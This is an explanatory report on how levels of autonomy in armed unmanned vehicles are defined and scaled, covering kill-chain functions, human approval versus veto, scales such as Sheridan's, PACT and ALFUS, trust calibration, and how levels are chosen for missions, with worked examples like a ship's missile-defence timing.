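# Levels of autonomy in armed unmanned vehicles and the trust needed to delegate lethal decisions

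## What does it mean to delegate a lethal decision to an unmanned vehicle?

An armed unmanned vehicle is an air, ground or sea vehicle with no one aboard that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. Examples include large aircraft that launch missiles, boats full of explosives, and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera and flies into the target. In the simplest arrangement, a person controls the vehicle by radio and makes every choice. Software can take over some or all of those choices. A vehicle's level of autonomy is how much of a given function it performs without a human.

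Delegating a lethal decision means letting software make a choice that a person would otherwise make during an attack, such as which of two lorries to hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objects to saying that weapons decide anything. It argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that a human always takes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. That is fair as a statement about who answers for the attack. But as the ICRC itself stresses, someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the precise timing and location of the strike, and may not even know them, so these are the choices being delegated.

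### One attack, function by function

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to destroying it the kill chain. The US military's version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to find, track and target anything moving on the earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) says that "engage" and "assess" were added later. People can complete the whole chain quickly even when they carry out every step themselves. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike in Baghdad in April 2003 in which Saddam Hussein was supposedly seen at about two in the afternoon, a B-1 bomber was given a new course at 2:48, and there was a large crater by three.

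The six-link kill chain is too coarse for questions of delegation, because the single term "target" can cover both choosing an object and deciding to attack it. Delegation is easier to analyze if targeting is divided into eight functions: search, detect, identify, track, select, decide to fire, fire, and assess the result.

Suppose a crew sends a drone to look for armoured vehicles along ten kilometres of road. Searching means moving the drone and its camera over the area. A pilot can do this by hand, or software can fly the drone in a pattern. Detecting means noticing that something is there, perhaps a warm shape under trees. A person watching the video may spot it, or software may draw a box around it on the screen.

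The next step is to identify the object, which means working out whether the shape is a tank, a tractor or an ambulance, and whose it is. People often rely on computers for this even when they make the final decision themselves. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft beyond visual range. A computer identifies the aircraft, usually from radar, and the pilot weighs that identification against the aircraft's altitude, speed and any signals marking it as friendly. Militaries have also long used machines for tracking, which means following the object as it moves.

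Then someone or something must select one vehicle as the target rather than the one behind it. Deciding to fire is a further step. The crew may have settled on the tank and still hold back because a family car has drawn level with it. Firing means releasing a weapon or, if the drone is the weapon, starting the final dive. Afterwards somebody has to assess whether the tank is out of action and whether the blast hurt anyone else. Software can do this too, and if it is also allowed to send a second drone whenever it judges that the first one failed, its assessment amounts to a new decision to fire.

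Software can perform most of these functions without much controversy. The disputes are about selecting targets and deciding to fire. The main definitions of an autonomous weapon, from the ICRC and the United States, both depend on whether the machine can "select and engage" targets by itself.

### Four levels of control

Four reference levels are enough to describe who holds those two functions. Engineers and militaries have drawn up longer formal scales.

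| Level | Who selects the target | What a human must do before the machine fires | Loop term | Nearest US term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remote control | A human | Give the command to fire | In the loop, in the broad sense | Remotely operated; semi-autonomous if the weapon homes in by itself |
| 2. Human approval | The machine proposes, a human accepts or refuses | Consent | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
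| 3. Human veto | The machine | Nothing, but a human can stop it in time | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| 4. Full autonomy | The machine | Nothing after activation | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

An FPV drone that its pilot flies by hand into a bunker is under remote control. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, is a good example of human approval. It can find and track a possible target, but an operator must make the final decision to attack or abort, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

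The clearest cases of human veto are defensive weapons on ships, vehicles and bases, such as the American Aegis and Patriot missile defences or the Dutch Goalkeeper. Incoming missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, so the system fires by preset rules while an operator watches. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such systems or were developing them. They also pointed out that the operator may be too late to prevent a mistaken shot and able only to prevent the next one.

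The standard example of full autonomy is the Israeli Harpy, which searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one when it finds it. The person who launches a Harpy knows what class of object it will attack but not which radar.

The American terms come from the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) and do not match the four levels exactly. "Semi-autonomous" covers any weapon meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. This includes systems that require human approval, but also a homing missile that a pilot fires at one chosen aircraft. An early example is the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Scharre and Horowitz class it as "in the loop" because a submarine crew had already found the ship and chosen to sink it.

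The word "autonomous" is even easier to misread. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Levels 3 and 4 are therefore both "autonomous" in American usage, and the directive has no separate name for unsupervised weapons. Summaries often obscure this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates the directive's definition with "human out of the loop" and then contrasts it with supervised weapons, although the directive's glossary counts those weapons as autonomous. The ICRC's definition also covers both kinds, and according to the ICRC, human operators supervise in real time almost all the autonomous weapons now in use. A report that a navy has "autonomous weapons" may therefore mean only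 that it has anti-missile guns that a sailor supervises and can switch off.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how precisely a human chose its target. Under the directive, an operator may select a group instead of a single object, but it must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks rather than every tank of a certain model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation its reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is no longer clear that a human selected what they hit.

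A level describes how people use a machine as much as what the machine can do. The Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but its users reportedly run it with a human "in the loop". A change of orders and settings could move the same drone from level 2 to level 3 without visibly changing how it flies.

### Flying alone and attacking alone

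Scharre and Horowitz argue that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless unless one specifies which task it performs alone. A self-driving car steers itself, but a passenger still picks the destination. Similarly, an armed drone may fly hundreds of kilometres without a pilot but still need a person's consent to fire. Conversely, a gun bolted to a ship's deck cannot travel by itself but may choose its own targets. The ICRC does not class a system as an autonomous weapon just because it can navigate by itself or lock on to a target that a person has already defined.

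Much of a Ukrainian long-range drone's mission can count as flying. Russian jamming often blocks or falsifies satellite navigation, so onboard software works out the drone's position by matching the roads, rivers and contours under the camera to stored satellite images, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). In the last phase, the software takes over from manual guidance and also analyses live video to identify military equipment. The drone's level of autonomy depends on whether a person must confirm what the software has recognised before the drone dives at it, not on its ability to navigate by landmarks.

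When the drone is itself the weapon, flying and attacking become the same act in the last few hundred metres. Many Ukrainian FPV drones have "last-mile targeting". The pilot clicks on an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone keeps flying towards it after jamming cuts the link, using what the Kyiv Independent describes as fairly simple machine vision. Velhan reports in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* that one such module, the TFL-1, guides the drone over the final 400 to 500 metres. Because a human has selected the target and decided to attack, this is still remote control with automated guidance at the end, but only as long as the software tracks the right object. If it loses a lorry behind a house and picks up a different one, the pilot has not chosen the new target and cannot correct the error with the link down.

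### Automatic, autonomous and AI-enabled

People also use "autonomous" to mean clever, which is different from acting without a human. Engineers often call a device automatic when it responds to its surroundings in a simple mechanical way, like a tripwire, and automated when it follows more elaborate rules. Some reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that nobody can predict their behaviour from their code. Scharre and Horowitz find no clear boundaries between these grades. In discussions of weapons, it is more useful to define autonomy by the machine's relation to its operator, as the four levels do. A landmine is mechanically simple, but it has no human in the loop once somebody has armed it. The ICRC therefore treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while Directive 3000.09 does not cover them.

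Artificial intelligence is one way to build autonomy, but there are older ones. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn trace the idea to a light-chasing "electric dog" of 1916, whose inventor promised it would steer boats and torpedoes to their targets. In the 1980s, the Patriot missile system and the US Navy's close-in guns could detect and fire at incoming threats. Most of today's autonomous weapons do use AI, but a narrow kind that can run on a small computer in the vehicle. Horowitz and Kahn see no clear use yet inside the weapon itself for large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

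An AI-enabled system need not be autonomous or even a weapon. Decision-support software recommends possible targets to a headquarters, where people decide whether to pass them on to the weapon operators. US Central Command used one such product, the Maven Smart System, during Operation Epic Fury. A remotely controlled drone may strike a target that software first proposed, so people cannot tell from the vehicle's level of autonomy how much of the whole attack depended on a machine.

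### Trust, and who does the trusting

Delegating any of these functions exposes people to the machine's mistakes. The worst mistake is a wrong engagement, an attack on a person or object that the commander did not intend or the law does not allow. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the machine where its failure would do harm. An officer needs more trust to let a drone finish an attack on its own near friendly trenches than over an empty test range, where little can go wrong.

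Reliance is what a person does. An operator who presses "approve" without looking at the picture relies on the software's label, whatever he thinks of it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later research builds on, distinguishes reliance from trust, which it defines as an attitude that comes a step before willingness. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Circumstances often interfere. A crew may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and an overloaded operator may accept alert after alert from software he doubts. Records of how often soldiers use a machine are therefore weak evidence of how far they trust it.

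A machine's trustworthiness is how far it deserves to be relied on for a specific task in a specific setting, and it does not automatically carry over to other tasks or settings. Software that reliably identifies tanks on open ground in June may miss the same tanks under snow and netting in January.

Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. An operator with calibrated trust in that software might accept its labels over open fields in summer but check each one by eye when there is snow. Lee and See give civilian examples of too much and too little trust. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Too little trust can also be dangerous with weapons, because a crew that switches off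 a sound missile defence puts lives at risk.

Several parties have to trust an armed vehicle, and they rely on it for different things. The operator relies on what it reports in the moment, such as the label "tank" being right. The commander, who is further away, must believe before launch that the vehicle will keep to its operating envelope, meaning the area, time, targets and conditions in which it is approved to act, and that the operator will catch what the software misses. The ICRC stresses that, under the laws of war, those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge its lawfulness and remain accountable for that judgement.

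The ministry or armed service that tests the vehicle, approves it and writes the rules for its use must also trust its own tests and, to some degree, the manufacturer. The public sees neither the tests nor the missions, so it can only judge the institution. Krause (2021) surveys the British debate in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* and reports considerable public opposition to lethal autonomous systems in Britain and the United States, and underdeveloped trust within the armed forces too, though on thin evidence. Krause adds that trust in a system depends partly on trust in whoever made and issued it. An operator at the front, who took no part in the tests and cannot repeat them, may have little other basis for trusting the vehicle.

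## How are levels of autonomy defined, and what does each scale measure?

Armed vehicles have no standard scale of autonomy, so a level is meaningful only when its scale is stated. In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, Ilachinski (2017) surveyed the field for CNA, a research centre that advises the US Navy, and found no universally accepted definition of autonomy or agreed way of classifying it. Kiernan writes in *Human Factors Considerations in Autonomous Lethal Unmanned Aerial Systems* that each branch of the US military has its own slightly different set of levels.

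The scales also measure different things. Some measure how much of a decision a person has handed over to the machine, while others measure what the machine can do or how difficult its task and surroundings are. The same weapon can therefore rank near the bottom of one scale and near the top of another, and both ratings can be correct.

### Ten levels from undersea robots

Most later scales descend from one that had nothing to do with weapons. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Nobody could then build an undersea robot that worked entirely by itself, so the practical question was how much help a computer should give the operator. Most people now meet the scale in the wording that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher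 Wickens gave it in 2000, which runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
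| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

The scale describes how a human and a computer divide one decision. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice before the human makes it. For weapons, the most important distinction is between level 5, where the computer attacks only if the operator approves, and level 6, where it attacks unless the operator vetoes it in time. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human learns afterwards, which is too late to prevent that attack but may allow a commander to stop another wrong one. The scale does not measure how hard the decision is, so even a landmine belongs at level 10.

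Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens thought a single level was not enough, because computers do more than make decisions. They gave a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Of the eight targeting functions, searching and detecting are mostly acquisition, while identifying and tracking are mostly analysis. Selecting a target and deciding to fire are decisions, firing is action, and assessing the result starts the cycle again. They rated THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, fairly high for acquiring and analysing information and for choosing a response, but low for action, because a human kept control of carrying out the response.

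A profile can distinguish between systems that have the same level for deciding. For example, two drones may both need an operator's approval before they attack, which puts both at level 5 for deciding. One shows its operator raw video, while the other shows only a map symbol labelled "tank", so its operator approves a conclusion that software has already reached.

### Scales for pilots and for weapons

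Around 2000, British defence researchers cut the ten levels to six for use in a fast-jet cockpit, where a pilot has no time for fine distinctions. In their scheme, Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), the pilot sets a level for each task, as a kind of contract with the computer. A pilot might let the computer release decoys on its own against incoming missiles but use weapons only with the pilot's permission.

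Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, later wrote a five-level scale specifically for attacks. It measures human control, and the first level has the most. At that level, a person must deliberate about the particular target before starting the attack. An operator with full control of the vehicle does not meet this standard if they destroy whatever appears on the screen without considering what it is.

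All these scales turn on consent, and they line up fairly well with the four reference levels:

| Reference level | Ten-level scale | PACT | Sharkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remote control | 1–4 | 0, commanded: the pilot does everything. 1, at call: the computer advises if asked. 2, advisory: the computer offers advice | 1: a human deliberates about the target before starting an attack. 2: a human chooses from a list that software supplies |
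| 2. Human approval | 5 | 3, in support: the computer acts if the pilot authorises it | 3: software selects the target and a human must approve |
| 3. Human veto | 6 | 4, direct support: the computer acts unless the pilot revokes the action | 4: software selects the target and a human has limited time to veto |
| 4. Full autonomy | 7–10 | 5, automatic: the computer acts by itself | 5: software selects the target and attacks without human involvement |

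### The Air Force Research Laboratory's scale of capability

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question*, a team at the US Air Force Research Laboratory wanted to measure how far a drone could replace a pilot's judgement. The team reasoned in 2002 that if algorithms were to take over pilots' decisions, specialists in human performance might already have suitable measures. It chose the OODA loop, a model of combat in which a pilot observes, orients, decides and acts. For each autonomous control level, the team described what a drone could do at each of those steps.

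At level 0, a person flies the drone remotely. At level 1, it carries out a mission that people planned in advance, and at level 2, the mission can change. A level 3 drone responds robustly to faults and events in flight, and a level 4 drone adapts to them. A level 5 drone coordinates with other vehicles in real time, and a level 6 drone cooperates with them. Levels 7 to 9, called battlespace knowledge, battlespace cognizance and battlespace swarm cognizance, each require a wider understanding of the fight than the level before. A level 10 drone is fully autonomous.

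These levels rise with a vehicle's skill and have little to do with what it is permitted to do. A drone that works alone is unlikely to get past level 4, even if it is allowed to choose its own targets, because the next levels involve other vehicles. Unarmed survey drones that divide an area among themselves could reach level 6. Researchers usually try to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Kiernan cites the laboratory's Bruce Clough for this distinction and gives the examples of a jellyfish, which is autonomous but not intelligent, and a child, who is intelligent but not autonomous. The laboratory's own levels nevertheless depend heavily on intelligence. A NASA programme for high-altitude science drones later found them too numerous and too nuanced for its missions.

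Some scales for drones in general cover only flying. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* grades flight control from fully manual to fully automatic at level 5. At level 3, the drone flies itself under certain conditions, with the operator as a fallback.

### ALFUS and its three axes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to combine human control, the task and the surroundings in one system. In July 2003 it convened a working group from more than 20 government organisations, which held 17 workshops by the end of 2007. Part of the demand came from Future Combat Systems, an Army programme whose engineers needed agreed terms to specify its large family of robotic vehicles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out the results.

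The ALFUS group first called its subject "levels of autonomy" but later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability", because a machine can work without humans and still not be highly autonomous. The group's example is a washing machine, which needs no human during a wash cycle. The framework therefore measures mission complexity and environmental complexity as well as independence from humans. In ALFUS, "level of autonomy" refers only to the human-independence axis, and the other two axes give it context.

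Human independence combines several metrics, including the share of mission time a human spends interacting with the machine and the share of the plan that humans prepared. Another metric grades the operator's authority, from assigning a whole mission to setting a route to moving individual motors. The machine's initiative is also graded. At the low end, humans decide what it should communicate, and at the high end, it finds the right person and negotiates. The group also listed the operator's mental workload but had not decided how to measure it. The options included the number of screens, the number of mouse clicks and the share of time an operator can look away. The group was also considering Sheridan's levels as another metric.

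The mission complexity metrics cover tasks, collaboration, planning during the mission, and situational awareness. A mission scores higher if it breaks down into many layers of subtasks or involves many linked decisions. Rules of engagement are treated as one factor in mission complexity, and permission to fire has no separate axis.

The group's main proposed measure of environmental complexity was the number of moves open to the machine divided by the number that serve its mission. On miles of flat, empty ground, every move serves the mission, so the ratio is 1. At a crossroads where only one of four exits is right, it is 4. If no move works, it is infinite. The ratio misses some kinds of difficulty, since a railway line and a tunnel through rubble both score 1. The group therefore added grades of difficulty, such as "highly restrictive" for a bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle. It also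 drafted checklists of terrain, weather, traffic, jamming, enemy fire and decoys, with sample scales such as the number of obstacles per square kilometre.

Huang and colleagues describe reference points on each axis and let users define the levels between them:

| Level | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |
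| 1 | Tasks for one subsystem | Static and simple, low risk | The human decides and sets waypoints, interacting 66–95% of the time |
| 4 | Tasks for one vehicle, limited replanning | Dynamic but simple, medium risk | The human approves decisions and sets tactical goals, interacting 36–65% of the time |
| 7 | Team missions, much replanning | Highly dynamic and adversarial, high risk | The machine informs humans, who set strategic goals and interact 6–35% of the time |
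| 10 | Missions for teams of teams, all planning in real time | Least margin for error, most uncertainty | Human interaction approaches zero |

### How ALFUS combines the scores

To score a vehicle, an analyst breaks its mission into tasks and subtasks, scores the lowest ones on every relevant metric, and averages the results upwards until each axis has a score. Some metrics can count for more than others. In a worked example about reconnaissance along a route, the vehicle must move to a position some distance from its objective. This subtask scores 6 on one metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2:

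(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8

The calculation divides by the number of metrics. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the total weight, 2.2, and give 7.1. The published method would therefore turn two perfect scores of 10 into 11 on a scale that stops at 10. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the weights should add up to a fixed number. For now, they recommend only two weights, 0 for an irrelevant metric and 1 for any other.

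Averages can also hide a serious weakness. A vehicle that scores 9 for tactical behaviour and 3 for perception averages 6, but it cannot use its tactical ability against things it fails to detect. Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower score in such cases.

The working group generally agreed that merging the three axes of mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence into one number would oversimplify. For example, one draft scheme scores each axis from 0 to 3 and adds the scores. A remotely controlled vehicle on a very complex mission in very complex surroundings gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, the same total as a vehicle that scores 2 on every axis.

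Because the environment axis adds points for difficult surroundings, a vehicle can score as more autonomous in a place where it needs more help. Suppose an armed ground vehicle patrols for two hours. In open desert, most moves are safe and little changes, so the environment scores about 1. The operator intervenes for six minutes, or 5% of the time, which puts human independence at about 9. In a city, the same patrol meets traffic, blind corners and people who move unpredictably, so the environment scores 7. The vehicle often stops and waits for help, which takes up an hour of the operator's time, and human independence falls to 4. If the mission scores 4 in both places, the vehicle totals 14 in the desert and 15 in the city, even though it needs ten times as much help in the city.

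The working group could not decide whether a level is absolute or only allows comparison among similar machines, since an ant and a robot may both act without any human and so share the top level. It also left unsolved the problem that a vehicle's level may change from minute to minute, so its nominal level may differ from its level at a given moment. The axes do not directly measure performance. Accuracy and safety margins belong to the mission's goals, so a machine could score highly for autonomy and often be wrong. Readiness levels for trusted autonomy are a separate tool, which grades how far a machine has been shown to merit reliance.

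### One loitering munition on every scale

A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area and dives on a target. Suppose a crew sends one to a 5 km by 5 km area of countryside for 40 minutes. It flies a search pattern by itself while its software looks for armoured vehicles. When it finds a match, it sends the operator a picture and dives ten seconds later unless the operator aborts. If jamming has cut the link, it dives anyway.

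| Scale | Link working | Link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Four reference levels | 3, human veto | 4, full autonomy |
| Ten-level scale | 6 | 10 in effect |
| Four functions | High for acquiring, analysing and acting; 6 for deciding | High for all four |
| PACT, for the attack | 4 | 5 |
| Sharkey | 4 | 5 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | About 2 | About 2 |
| ALFUS, human independence | From 1 to nearly 10, depending on what counts as interaction | Near 10 |
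| Flight-control levels | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |

The jamming greatly changes the munition's level on all the scales of consent, even though its hardware and software are the same. On the Air Force Research Laboratory's scale, the munition stays near the bottom whether or not anyone can stop it, because it works alone, follows a simple plan and has little awareness of the battle. The survey drones that divide an area among themselves would rank well above it, though they pose no danger to anyone.

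One ALFUS metric, the share of mission time the operator spends interacting, gives contradictory scores depending on whether watching counts as interaction. The operator spends about one minute of the 40-minute mission giving commands, or 2.5%, which suggests a score close to 10. But the veto is useful only if someone is watching. If the operator watches the screen for 36 minutes and that counts as interaction, the share is 90% and the score is 1. Huang and colleagues mention that analysts might separate monitoring time from other interaction time, but they had not yet worked this out. Their reference points include human approval, at level 4, but no veto.

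ALFUS may not cover loitering munitions, which search like drones but end their flight like missiles. Its definition of an unmanned system includes aerial vehicles and "unattended munitions" but excludes missiles, rockets and artillery.

The consent scales are incomplete too, because they give the munition the same level whether the crew assigns it a field where scouts have just seen three tanks or a district 50 kilometres across. In the field, the crew has nearly chosen the target already. Directive 3000.09 accounts for this difference.

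### The case against single numbers

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Defense Department, recommended in 2012 that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". Its task force had seen the armed services spend time and money on competing definitions and on roadmaps that treated each level as an engineering milestone. It blamed a misreading of Sheridan, who had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer share work at a given moment. Developers had treated his levels as stages of development that a vehicle passes through in order.

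Real missions mix levels of autonomy. A drone may follow its route without human input while an analyst studies its video and a commander decides whether to fire, and the mix changes between take-off, search and attack. A single number for the whole vehicle can't show these differences. The hypothetical munition illustrates the problem, since it needs no human to fly but lets its operator veto the attack as long as the link works.

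The task force also argued that levels draw engineers' attention to the machine and away from the people who work with it. It thought this led to brittle systems, which do well in expected conditions, fail in others, and need extra staff to fill the gaps. It cited surveillance drones as an example of unexpected staffing needs. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, and a single patrol could need 170 people. This shows how many people an unmanned aircraft can depend on, but it is weak evidence against scales because demand for patrols had more than quadrupled.

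The task force also complained that talk of levels feeds fears of machines beyond control. It insisted that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, because humans supervise every system to some degree. This is true in that someone always sets the limits, but a crew that launches a Harpy does not know which radar it will hit.

The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels with a framework for examining a system's design. Designers would consider what each person needs from the system, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, and how the division of work changes during a mission. They would also state what the design gives up, such as the ability to handle surprises in exchange for the best performance in familiar conditions. Bornstein (2015) later used the framework in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* to introduce the Defense Department's research on autonomy.

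Psychologists worry about whether levels of autonomy predict how people behave. Research on these levels suggests, for instance, that operators who hand over more of a decision cope worse when the machine fails. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on levels may not describe operators' behaviour in complex systems. They want researchers to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face.

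Giving a machine more control often doesn't leave the human with less, although a single scale from human to machine also implies that it does. For example, software that steadies an FPV drone in gusty wind takes over part of the flying and gives the pilot more control over where the drone goes.

### Separate levels for separate functions

Levels of autonomy can also be set separately for each job, instead of as a single number for the whole system. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* describes a prototype control station for several drones, with a separate set of levels for each of four jobs: allocating tasks, planning routes, analysing imagery and controlling weapons. A crew could leave route planning entirely to software and still keep the weapons under close control. The US Air Force has a similar aim, which it calls "flexible autonomy", in which control of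 a task, a function or a whole vehicle passes back and forth between an airman and the machine as needed.

War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* also rejects a unified scale, because people use "autonomy" for three independent things: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it takes over. A landmine is simple and unsupervised, yet it takes over the decision whether to kill. A navigation program may be far more complex but only choose which valley to follow.

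Rating each of the eight targeting functions on ten levels is precise, but it allows 100 million possible profiles. An engineer needs only a few of them for one vehicle, but no ministry could write a rule that covers them all.

### Coarse levels in law and policy

Users told the ALFUS working group that engineers and testers needed technical detail, while decision makers needed a short description they could grasp easily. The Defense Science Board task force's July 2012 report dealt mainly with design, and the Defense Department used coarse categories in policy despite the report's advice. The department issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 that November and kept its broad categories in the 2023 revision.

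An engineer can't tell from the label "human veto" how a drone should behave when its link fails. But a government that wants to forbid attacks without human consent needs a distinction that commanders, manufacturers and courts can all recognise, and the one between approval and veto is clear enough for that.

Supporters of coarse levels often point to cars. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, air power analyst Heather Penney calls the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels a good starting point. At levels 0 to 2 a human is driving and must supervise, even if the car brakes by itself and keeps to its lane, while at levels 3 and 4 the human is not driving. Much of the scale's value for policy comes from this boundary between levels 2 and 3. A scale for weapons needs a boundary based on who decides to attack.

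A coarse level can also make poor human oversight look better than it is. If an operator approves a strike after three seconds with a blurred image, that counts as human approval, just as it would after an hour with several sources. A rule that specifies only the level would treat both cases alike, so rule-writers may also have to specify how much time and information an operator must have.

Another kind of scale covers groups of drones that coordinate among themselves. In *From Remote Control to Collaborative Swarm Intelligence*, the company Palladyne AI complains that dozens of firms use "autonomous swarm" for anything from basic collision avoidance to fully collaborative intelligence. It proposes levels of swarming that would do for drones what the engineers' levels did for cars. The proposal is not a military standard. Like the upper levels of the Air Force Research Laboratory's scale,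 it measures coordination, not permission to fire.

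## How is the right level chosen for a given vehicle and mission?

Designers build a range of levels into each targeting function, the ministry that approves the weapon narrows that range, and the commander picks a level from what remains for a particular mission.

Each function has a minimum level of autonomy, below which the mission would fail. This minimum is higher when people have too little time to act, the radio link is likely to fail, or one operator controls many vehicles. The risk of a wrong engagement sets a maximum level, which is lower when civilians are near the target, the target is hard to recognise, or a mistake can't be undone. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level is acceptable, and the commander has to change the mission, use a different weapon or hold back.

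### A procedure for choosing

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes the best-known procedure. Designers first pick a provisional level for each of the four functions, from acquiring information to acting. Because automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them, designers then work out how those levels would affect the operator's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. If the effects are bad, they change the levels and check again. After that they consider how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be and how easily it fits with other systems.

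Suppose designers want software to label the vehicles in a drone's video. This would spare the operator hours of watching an empty road. But an operator who sees only labels may lose track of the surroundings, stop checking whether the labels are right and, after a year, be worse at recognising vehicles unaided. The designers might therefore show the video beside each label and have operators practise without the software. If the software then confuses tanks with tractors in tests when the vehicles are under trees, the designers might allow its use only over open ground.

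The procedure is more useful as a checklist than as a formula, because it does not specify how much weight to give each consideration. Sheridan himself later doubted that dividing work between people and machines could be made a science, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. The procedure also depends on predicting how operators will behave, and Jamieson and Skraaning think models of this kind do that poorly in complex systems.

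*Autonomy in Defence Systems* (Kuptel and Williams, 2014) gives policymakers a shorter list of factors from a NATO-led project: the type of decision, the command relationship between human and machine, the operating environment, the risk if the machine is wrong, and the military benefit of automating the function. If automating a function brings little benefit, there is no reason to accept even a small risk.

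Changing the level of autonomy of just one function can matter a great deal, as Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez show for aircraft in "Choosing the Level of Autonomy", a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*. Most collision-avoidance systems detect the danger and work out an escape manoeuvre, but the pilot must carry it out. Theunissen and Suarez put this at level 4 of Sheridan's ten. At level 7, the system carries out the manoeuvre itself and informs the pilot. Some US Air Force F-16 fighters have a system that can override the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Its first officially recognised save of an aircraft on a mission was in November 2014.

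### Time available

A ship's defence against missiles shows how lack of time can rule out human approval. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second and the ship's radar detects it 5 km away. It will arrive in 5,000 ÷ 300 = 16.7 seconds, but the crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Assume the ship must stop the missile at least 1 km away, its interceptors average 600 metres per second, and the software takes 3 seconds to track and classify the missile and 1 second to launch an interceptor.

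| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Missile's flight from detection to the ship | 16.7 |
| Last kilometre, where an interception is too close | −3.3 |
| Interceptor's flight to the 1 km line | −1.7 |
| Tracking and classification | −3.0 |
| Launch | −1.0 |
| Left for a human decision | 7.7 |

A trained operator who is already watching the screen can press a button in under eight seconds, but can hardly investigate in that time whether the software is right.

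Even that margin disappears if the crew wants time for a second shot. Without any human delay, the first interceptor leaves after 4 seconds and meets the missile after 8.2 seconds, about 2.5 km from the ship. If it misses, the software might need 2 seconds to detect the miss and 1 second to launch again, so the second interceptor leaves after 11.2 seconds, and it has to leave by 11.7. The operator would therefore have to approve the first shot within about 0.7 seconds and the second instantly. Only human veto or full autonomy would work, and the operator would mostly exercise the veto by switching the system off before a missile appears.

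More autonomy cannot always make up for a lack of time. If the missile flew at 900 metres per second, the interceptor would have to leave within 2.8 seconds, before the software had finished classifying the target. A radar that detected the same missile at 15 km would give the operator about ten seconds to decide. The level of autonomy a ship needs therefore depends on its sensors as well as on the threat.

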